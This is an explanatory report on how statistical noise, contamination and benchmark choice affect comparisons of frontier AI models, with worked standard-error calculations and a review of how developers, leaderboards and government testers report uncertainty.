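# Communicating evaluation uncertainty when policymakers compare frontier AI models

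## What do comparisons of frontier models measure, and who relies on them?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few American companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) and a few Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba) build them and release new ones often. Google released four in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. Nobody can tell how capable a model is by looking inside it, so people give models the same tasks and count the successes. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

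A benchmark score is the rate at which a model succeeded at a specific set of tasks, under a specific scoring rule and with specific software around it. Officials and journalists mostly want to know something broader, such as which country leads or whether a model could help an attacker, and drawing those conclusions from a score requires further evidence. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued in The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) that benchmarks "lack construct validity", meaning that their makers have not established that the tests measure what they are supposed to. The safety researcher Lawrence Chan was less critical in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), writing that a large gap is reasonable evidence that the higher scorer is the better model, but that a difference of less than one percentage point probably means very little.

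### From one question to a place on a leaderboard

HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 hard academic questions, half of them on reasoning and half on knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it and publishes its procedure in enough detail for a reader to follow a single question through it.

The firm's software sends the question to the model with a prompt. For Humanity's Last Exam, the older test that HLE-Diamond refines, the prompt is an instruction to give an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence figure between 0% and 100%. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. The firm normally sets it at 0.6 for models that reason before answering, so the same model can answer the same question differently on another run. If the connection fails, the software retries up to 30 times.

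Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, marks the responses. It receives the question, the response and the official answer, and returns a yes or a no. Artificial Analysis chose it after checking its verdicts against human ones. The tested model's score is the percentage of yes verdicts over the 1,000 questions. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 68% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the highest score of any model on that test.

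The *harness* is the software, prompts, tools and budgets used to produce such a number. A label in the model's name, such as "high" or "max", often shows one part of the harness, the effort setting, which is roughly how much work the model does before it answers. Two entries with the same name but different labels count as separate competitors in a ranking.

The 68% then goes into a *composite index*, one number that combines results from several benchmarks. The firm's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. HLE-Diamond supplies 10% of it, so a single HLE-Diamond question can move the index by a hundredth of a point. Questions in other tests count for far more. CritPt v2, a physics test, also supplies 10%, but the index uses only 40 of its questions, and the model attempts each one five times. Solving one of these problems on all five attempts instead of none raises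 the index by a quarter of a point.

The leaderboard ranks models by their index scores. On 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with 57, a gap equivalent to about four physics problems. A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, which Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

### Who publishes comparisons

The oldest form of comparison is the *developer table*, in which a company launching a model prints its scores beside those of its rivals. The company chooses the tests, the prompts and the rival versions. Chan's examples from 2024 show that such a table can favor the developer even when every score is accurate. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a broad knowledge test, using a prompt that made the model reason step by step, and compared this with rivals' scores from runs without such a prompt.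 Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The caption mentioned the prompt for GPT-4o but didn't say that the other models had been tested without it.

*Human-preference rankings* use people's votes instead of an answer key. On the website Arena, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the names appear only after the vote, and that a statistical method similar to chess ratings turns the wins and losses into a score for each model. The text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November drew on 9.2 million votes and covered 427 models. Arena describes it as a ranking of which model is best at "everyday chat". That description is fair, because the votes record which answers visitors liked, and a visitor may like a wrong answer.

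Several publishers produce composite indices, and they build them differently. Artificial Analysis sets the weight of each test by hand. The research group Epoch AI combines a much larger set of results, with more gaps, from its own runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Its Epoch Capabilities Index uses *item response theory* (IRT), a statistical method from school examinations that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together from right and wrong answers. Epoch AI applies it to models' scores on whole benchmarks instead of answers to individual questions. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the expected score is higher for more able models and lower for less able ones. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.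 The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a score of 155 has meaning only in relation to other models on the scale.

Governments also test models, through bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese *open-weight model*, meaning that others can download its trained parameters and run it themselves. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated a *capability lag* of roughly eight months, the time between the release of an earlier model that scored about as well and the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Publishing such results depends on political permission.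 In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed an account that the administration had directed CAISI to stop issuing public reports on leading models' capabilities.

### The decisions that comparisons feed

The most ordinary use of model comparisons is deciding which model to buy. A ministry that wants an assistant for its staff has to choose one, and few ministries can run their own tests. In January 2026, CAISI asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmarking. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, listed procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. This is evidence that the reports are meant to inform purchases, but it doesn't show that a score has decided one.

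The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, partly to slow Chinese AI, so a growing lag between Chinese and American models can be mistaken for proof that the policy works. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put a possible lag of up to nine months in the same headline as export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another. A nine-month lag could come from scarce chips, but also from less money or from the choice of tests.

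Rules on open-weight models are also based on comparisons. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in the American economy. It attributes their spread to cost, customization and "near-frontier performance", which is a claim about benchmark results. It also warns that such models can differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The chairmen therefore rely on test results to judge the models' capabilities but doubt them as evidence of safety. These positions are compatible because the usual capability benchmarks do not test security.

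A *safety threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or a government requires extra safeguards or holds a model back. Applying one turns a score into a yes-or-no decision, and the choice of statistical method can change the answer. Chan describes an early case in which OpenAI tested whether access to GPT-4 helped people with the steps toward a biological weapon. OpenAI divided the work into five stages, applied a correction suited to five unrelated experiments, and reported no statistically significant effect. Adding the stages together, as parts of one task, did produce a significant effect for people who already had some expertise. This study compared people with and without a model, but the same problem arises when two models score on either side of a threshold.

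Press accounts of which model leads reach legislators sooner than any technical appendix. On 19 November, Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reported that Google's new Gemini 4 Neon ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. Four days later the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) also reported Neon in third place, but on Arena. The matching rank was a coincidence, since different models were ahead of Neon on each list. On the index they were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). On Arena they were two other Google models. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh there, and Arena's own page of 22 November showed no OpenAI model in the first fifteen. That same week, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra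 first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. A reporter that week could therefore have named any of three models as the leader and cited a real ranking in support.

### Three separate doubts

*Sampling noise* is variation in a score that comes from which questions the testers asked and how the model happened to answer them. It can be calculated as a *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates. A *95% confidence interval* extends roughly two standard errors either side of the score. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Charts show the interval as an error bar and tables print it after a ± sign, but not all publishers use the 95% version. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported scores of 1,527 ±10 and 1,520 ±5 for Arena's top two models in the week to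 22 November, with a note that readers should treat gaps within the margin as ties. A *paired comparison*, which compares two models question by question on the same test, usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them than two separate scores do.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, or somewhere the model can access them during the test. It usually raises scores, because a model that has been given an answer can repeat it, but the size of the increase is usually unknown. Older benchmarks are more likely to be contaminated. The Markup found that some popular benchmarks were already several years old in 2024, which left plenty of time for them to enter training data. The main defense is a *held-out test*, whose questions the testers keep from developers and the public. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis announced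 more private test sets "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and by late October tests with private questions or held-out answers made up 60% of its index. A developer can also tune a model to the style of a familiar benchmark without ever seeing the questions. Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, Epoch AI's index would understate how far those models trail the leading ones.

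*Benchmark selection*, the choice of which tests to run, report or combine, is a different problem because it can change a comparison even when every score is accurate. When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its index in October 2026, it changed what the index measured, and the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12.

The last two doubts are hard to separate in real data. CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public set of science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Contamination of GPQA-Diamond could explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, but the two tests also cover different subjects, and both models score so near the top on GPQA-Diamond that there is little room for a gap.

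An error bar accounts for only one source of uncertainty. In an invented example, models A and B take the same test of 1,000 law questions. A gets 790 right (79%) and B gets 730 (73%). The usual 95% confidence intervals are about ±2.5 points for A and ±2.8 for B. The intervals do not overlap, and a newspaper reports that A is clearly ahead.

Now suppose that 300 of the questions, with answers, were in A's training data, and that A got all 300 right. Of the 700 questions it had not seen, A got 490 right, or 70%. B had seen none of the questions in advance and got 511 of those 700 right, or 73%. A therefore has no lead on unseen questions, and its 70% lies far outside the error bar around its published 79%. Asking more questions would not correct the published score if the same share had leaked. With 4,000 questions, the error bar would shrink by half, to about ±1.3, but it would still be centered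 on 79%.

Even if there had been no leak and A's 79% were valid, that score could mislead the ministry reading the newspaper, which wants a model to maintain its old software. On a programming test with equally narrow error bars, B scores 68% and A 55%. Both sets of error bars are correct, but each describes only how far the score might move if the testers drew another batch of the same kind of question. The error bars on the law test therefore don't show how much the results might change on programming questions.

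## How large is the statistical noise in a benchmark score?

A model that scores 50% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%. With 1,000 questions, the interval narrows to about 47% to 53%, still wider than many gaps between neighboring models on a leaderboard. Miller (2024) explains how to calculate these intervals for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and much of the later work builds on or disputes that paper.

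Miller, who works at Anthropic, assumed that the questions in a test are a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that the testers could equally well have used. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a shorter account of the same method, calls this pool the "question universe". A buyer or an official usually wants to know the model's success rate over the whole pool, which the test score estimates.

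Suppose the model would get a share p of the pool right. On a random question it scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the n questions are independent of one another, their variances add up to np(1 − p). The score is the number of right answers divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². That leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root:

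SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

Nobody knows p, so testers use the measured score in its place. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center, which is where the "roughly two standard errors" of a 95% confidence interval come from. These are the margins in percentage points:

| Number of questions | Score near 50% | Score near 90% |
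|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17.9 | ±10.7 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±5.9 |
| 198 | ±7.0 | ±4.2 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±2.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±0.8 |

Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The margin covers noise from both the choice of questions and the variation in the model's answers. For a score of 90% on 30 questions, the top of the range is above 100%, a sign that the formula is unreliable for small tests.

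### Questions that come in groups

The calculation depends on the questions being independent, and on some benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all the questions about it wrong, so ten questions on one passage carry less information than ten on different passages. MGSM similarly has related questions, because it consists of the same school mathematics problems in many languages.

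Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, a technique from the social sciences. It adds a term for questions from the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions, s̄ is the average score on the test, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of questions within the same group. When a model tends to get a whole group right or a whole group wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If all the answers in each group are right or wrong together, each group counts as a single question.

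Miller calculated both versions from the results of Anthropic's models. On DROP the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, and on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. DROP has 9,622 questions, but they are about only 588 passages. Because its standard error tripled, the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. A benchmark can therefore be less precise than its number of questions suggests.

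### The gap between two models

A comparison needs the standard error of a difference. If two models answered separate sets of questions, it is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is larger than either model's own standard error. If they answered the same questions, the noise partly cancels. A batch that happens to be hard lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them mostly intact. The formula for a paired comparison takes this into account:

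SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

The symbol ρ is the correlation between the two models' question-by-question results. It is 0 if one model's success on a question does not help predict the other's, and approaches 1 the more often they succeed and fail on the same questions.

Two scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares a Chinese open-weight model with others, show how much depends on ρ. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 ± 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 ± 1.5. The ± figures are standard errors, and the formula reproduces both. For GLM-5.2, √(0.914 × 0.086/198) is 0.020, or 2.0 points. The scores correspond to 181 and 189 correct answers, so the 4.1-point gap is eight questions.

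If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(2.0² + 1.5²), or 2.5 points. The gap is then 1.6 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 9.0 points. Since that range includes zero, chance could plausibly explain GPT-5.5's lead. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.5, the standard error falls to √(6.25 − 3.0), or 1.8 points. The gap is then 2.3 standard errors, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 7.6 points, and most statisticians would call it significant.

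The 0.5 is an assumption, because the correlation can't be calculated from CAISI's table, which gives totals rather than the answers to each question. It is a reasonable value, though, since Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score on many tests. For two models with similar scores, this implies a correlation of 0.5.

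Within Anthropic's range, however, the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may or may not be statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.3, the gap is 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual threshold of 1.96, and at 0.7 it is 2.9. The result is also sensitive to how many misses the models share. GLM-5.2 missed 17 questions and GPT-5.5 missed nine. If they shared seven misses, GPT-5.5 alone solved ten questions and GLM-5.2 alone solved two. Equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided about 4% of the time, which passes the customary 5% test. With one fewer shared miss, the split is 11 to three and the figure is about 6%, which does not pass.

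Other gaps in the same table don't depend on any such assumption. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GPT-5.5 scored 78.0 ± 2.6 and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5, a difference of seven standard errors even without pairing. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8 ± 5.4, slightly higher than GLM-5.2, but without pairing the gap is less than a third of a standard error, which is too small to show which model is better.

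Counting how many tests each model "won" can mislead for the same reason. Miller shows this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 problems. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, and by 2.7 points on MGSM. Only Galleon's lead is distinguishable from noise, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points. The paired intervals for Dreadnought's two leads include zero once Miller adjusts for the groups in MGSM. A reader who saw only the scores would probably choose Dreadnought, because it won two of the three tests, and by wider margins.

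### What repeated attempts can fix

Testers often let a model try each question several times and average the results. Whether this helps depends on where the noise comes from. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts:

Var(score) = (variance between questions + average variance within a question/K)/n

Increasing K, the number of attempts per question, averages away the variance within each question, which comes from changes in the model's answers between attempts. It can't reduce the variance between questions, which exists because some are harder than others.

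Miller considers a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. Two attempts at each question reduce the total variance by a third, and four attempts reduce it by half. More attempts can reduce it by at most two thirds, which would make the confidence interval about 42% narrower.

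Repeated runs helped much less on real coding problems. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so repetition could remove little randomness. Unlimited runs could narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic one. The models ran at a low temperature of 0.3, and the benefit should be larger at the higher temperatures that many testers use.

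Wang found that averaging over several attempts can greatly sharpen a comparison, which seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues. The findings are compatible because Wang measured the difference between two models on the same questions, while Zhou and colleagues measured the uncertainty of single scores. Pairing results by question removes much of the noise from question difficulty. Much of the remaining noise is luck in individual answers, which averaging reduces. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 tasks. Without pairing or averaging, the gap between them must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Either technique alone lowers that to eight points, and both together lower it to between two and four. When testers run a benchmark several times but publish only the average, outsiders can't get the full benefit because they need the results for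 each question.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the next word it rates most likely, also steadies the answers and takes less computation than repeating each question. Miller advises against it. In a true-or-false test, a model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly would always get it right, and one with a 40% chance would always get it wrong. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, this removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single attempt stays the same, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. The change can also shift the average score, and it measures the model at a setting that its users may never choose.

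### How small a gap a test can detect

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison at the 5% significance level, the number of independent questions they need is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where δ is the smallest gap they want to be able to detect and V is the variance of the difference between the models on one question. The 1.96 guards against false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% target. With a plausible V of 1/9, Miller finds that detecting a gap of three points takes about 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The gap enters the formula as a square, so under the same assumptions a gap of one point takes about 8,700. Few benchmarks are that long, which supports Chan's view that a lead of under one point means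 very little.

Many well-known tests have far fewer than 1,000 questions. For a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, Miller calculates that a single attempt per question could reliably detect only gaps of 13.2 points or more. Ten attempts per question would reduce that to 7.5 points. These figures assume an even spread of difficulty, and the noise is smaller when both models score above 90%, as GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did. Given the paired calculation's standard error of 1.8 points, the smallest gap CAISI could detect with 80% power would be about five points.

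If the true gap equals the observed gap of 4.1 points, a comparison of this size would find a significant difference only about six times in ten. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that the two models are equally good. This matters when an official wants to show that a foreign model has caught up, because a short test makes it easy to find no significant difference.

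### Small tests and perfect scores

The usual interval relies on the bell curve, which is a good approximation only when a test has enough questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how often the interval contains the true success rate by simulating tests for which that rate was known. The paper drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, it simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 tests in all.

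On tests with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should. They missed even more often on shorter tests. The *bootstrap*, a popular alternative that resamples a test's results thousands of times, also produced intervals that missed too often.

Two other methods performed well at every size. The *Wilson interval* shifts the center of the range away from 0% and 100% and keeps some width even when every answer is right. The *Bayesian interval* starts by assuming that all success rates are equally likely and updates with each result. Both take a few lines of code. For small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian interval that accounted for the groups contained the true value as often as it should.

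Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, so their dispute with Miller is about shorter tests. They decline to say how many questions make the formula safe, because the number depends on the circumstances. GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, falls in between. GPT-5.5 answered 189 of them correctly, which gives a usual interval of 92.6% to 98.4% and a Wilson interval of 91.6% to 97.6%. The shift of about one point is tolerable for most purposes, but it is as large as many of the leads that make headlines.

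The usual formula fails when a model gets a perfect score. CAISI's table gives GPT-5.5 a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on OTIS-AIME 2025, a test of 30 competition-style mathematics problems. The arithmetic is correct, because p(1 − p) is zero when p is 1, but taken literally the result means that there is no uncertainty about how well the model performs, even though it attempted only 30 problems.

If GPT-5.5 actually failed one in ten problems of this kind, it would still have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of getting 30 in a row right. By the customary 5% standard, 30 successes out of 30 rule out only failure rates above roughly 9.5%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals, which divide the 5% between the two ends of the range, both extend to a failure rate of about 11%. A failure rate near zero and one near 10% have very different implications for someone deciding whether to let a model work without supervision.

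CAISI probably gave each model several attempts at each problem, because other scores in the same row, such as 98.6 and 97.1, don't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30. If so, a perfect score is stronger evidence that GPT-5.5 can reliably solve these 30 problems. It is hardly any stronger as evidence about other problems, because there are still only 30 different problems.

### Accuracy on this test or on tests like it

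After a perfect score, we can thus be nearly certain how well a model performs on one set of questions but still quite uncertain about its skill. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) uses separate terms for these two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all similar questions.

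An example from Wang shows how two models can differ on one measure and not on the other. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Both would give the same answers if asked again, so B's benchmark accuracy is certainly higher. But A could easily score higher on another 100 questions from the same source. The number of right answers has a standard deviation of five from one set of questions to the next, so a lead of two is unremarkable.

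Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a reasoning test) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). According to NIST's summary of the report, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, but not in generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of similar questions. Repeated runs can make the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy very small, but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from which questions ended up in the test.

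Choosing the wrong formula can therefore make an interval too wide or too narrow. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake that gives the wrong interval for both. Treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for those 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking of 16 models were too close to tell apart.

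Keller and colleagues also propose getting more precision from the same data with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a form of regression that, like item response theory, estimates ability and difficulty together. The method treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from a distribution. In their study, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging but had narrower intervals.

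The method can also distinguish between models or tasks with the same average. A group of the models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. When the models repeated a question, their results were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their success also varied more between questions. A buyer who needs the same answer every time couldn't see this difference from the average alone.

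The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. In a typical model, the analyst assumes that question difficulties follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve, that a specific S-shaped curve relates ability and difficulty to the chance of a right answer, and that repeated attempts at the same question are independent. If a test consists of some trivial questions and some impossible ones, with few in between, a bell curve may describe it badly and the interval may be too narrow. NIST says that the method offers some ways to check its assumptions, and that the gain in precision depends on specifying the model well. Simple averages give wider intervals but need fewer assumptions, so they are easier to defend to a skeptical audience.

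### Variation between runs and machines

Much of the recent evidence on noise comes from tests of *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models with two sets of agent software on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It ran each combination ten times at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who ran the test once could have reported any score between the best and the worst.

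A small difference early in a task can decide the outcome. In one case, two runs of the same model at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). One run then planned to search for a piece of code, while the other planned to check the source code first. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

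The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this much variation, reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures apply only to accuracy on the benchmark itself, because every run used the same 500 tasks. For one agent with an average score of 34.4%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run. That figure already includes variation from both the runs and the choice of tasks, so adding the 1.5 points would count the variation between runs twice.

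On some tests, the grading adds noise. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same system on LiveMCPBench, a test of 95 tasks that require software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The usual formula, which covers both the choice of tasks and the randomness in the answers, gives only 4.7 points at the average score. In LiveMCPBench, a language model writes new grading criteria for each task on every run and then applies them. If the criteria are stricter in some runs than in others, the scores on many tasks shift together, which the usual formula doesn't account for. This could well raise the standard deviation to 5.4 points, although that figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 23 runs.

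Other tests vary much less from run to run. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models operate particle physics software, reports five repeated runs of ten models. On its main set of 28 tasks, the standard deviation between runs averaged 1.3 points. Close agreement between runs does not reduce the uncertainty from having few tasks. With 28 pass-or-fail tasks and a success rate of 70%, the usual standard error for new tasks of the same type is about 8.7 points.

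Even the choice of computer can change a score. A model produces text by adding up long series of numbers, and the computer rounds each intermediate result. Because of this rounding, (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and how many questions they process together. The differences are tiny, but when two possible next words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then be different.

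Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on four small models. They kept the temperature at zero and tested 12 setups, combining two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes. For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation across the setups was 9.15 points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and about one point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all the variation, but few operators use it because it needs more memory and computing time.

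Large models may be more or less sensitive than these small ones. This matters for government comparisons because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it rented, with three types of Nvidia chip, but reached the American models through their developers' cloud services. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, which makes a serious fault in its setup unlikely. However, a check against a single published score can't rule out a shift of a point or two.

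## Do developers, leaderboards and governments report this noise?

Most published comparisons don't report this noise. The best count comes from academic papers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The team, led from the Oxford Internet Institute, began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search reduced these to 2,189 papers, of which only 14 dated from 2018 or 2019. A language model then screened out most of those, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately across the questionnaire, so the 16% is approximate.

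The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) accurately described the figure to the press as the share of studies that used statistical methods when comparing models. It added that differences reported without such methods could be due to chance. That warning is fair for small gaps, but a 30-point lead on 1,000 questions doesn't need a statistical test.

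In the review, only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling to choose any of their questions. The usual standard error assumes a random sample, so on most benchmarks even a correctly calculated error bar relies on an assumption that the benchmark's makers did not try to meet.

The review stops at 2024 and excludes tests that companies released without peer review, so it doesn't cover what developers report when they launch a model. Reporting may well be worse there. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), an audit of public results, found that developers documented their test conditions less fully than outside testers did.

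### What developers and leaderboards print

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, looked at how several publishers label their error bars. The rows below on Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Scale AI, Epoch AI and METR come from that article. The company Scale AI runs leaderboards, and the research group METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

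| Publisher and result | Shown with the score | How the publisher explains it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, launch tables for GPT-6 Astra | Nothing | |
| Anthropic, recent benchmark charts | Error bars | "bootstrap sampling within problems" |
| Google DeepMind, a mathematics system | ± figure | Standard error |
| Scale AI, leaderboards | ± figure | "Range" |
| Epoch AI, interactive charts | Error bars | Standard error, but only in two views |
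| METR, task lengths | Error bars | 95% confidence interval |
| Artificial Analysis, headline index score | Nothing | |
| Artificial Analysis, 3D design ranking | Range | 95% confidence interval |
| Arena, text ranking | ± figure | Gaps within the margin are ties, according to IT之家 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model launched in September 2026, has nine tables of results with 40 rows in total, and every score is a single number. Some scores are very close, such as the 53.3%, 53.4% and 53.5% that three models scored on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, a coding test. The GPQA Diamond row includes a score of 94.6%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 198. OpenAI therefore probably averaged several attempts, but its general note on method doesn't give the number of attempts.

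That note does explain that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", which adds an upward bias. Suppose a model performs equally well at five effort settings, and its scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the typical figure in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests of agents. The best of the five scores will then be about 1.7 points too high on average. The bias shrinks if one setting is clearly better than the others, but the highest setting isn't always the best. Franzen (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored lower on FrontierCode 2.0 at its highest setting than at a lower one.

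Claims that two models are close need an uncertainty interval as much as claims that one is ahead. In November, OpenAI said that its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) repeated the figure without a margin of error. A buyer considering the cheaper model would want to know whether the real gap could be five points.

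Anthropic has disclosed more about its runs. According to Digital Applied (2026), the coding scores in the *system card* for Claude Fable 5, the technical document released with the model in June 2026, were generally averages over five trials. Anthropic took its rivals' scores from their own published cards rather than rerunning those models, and such totals don't allow a paired comparison.

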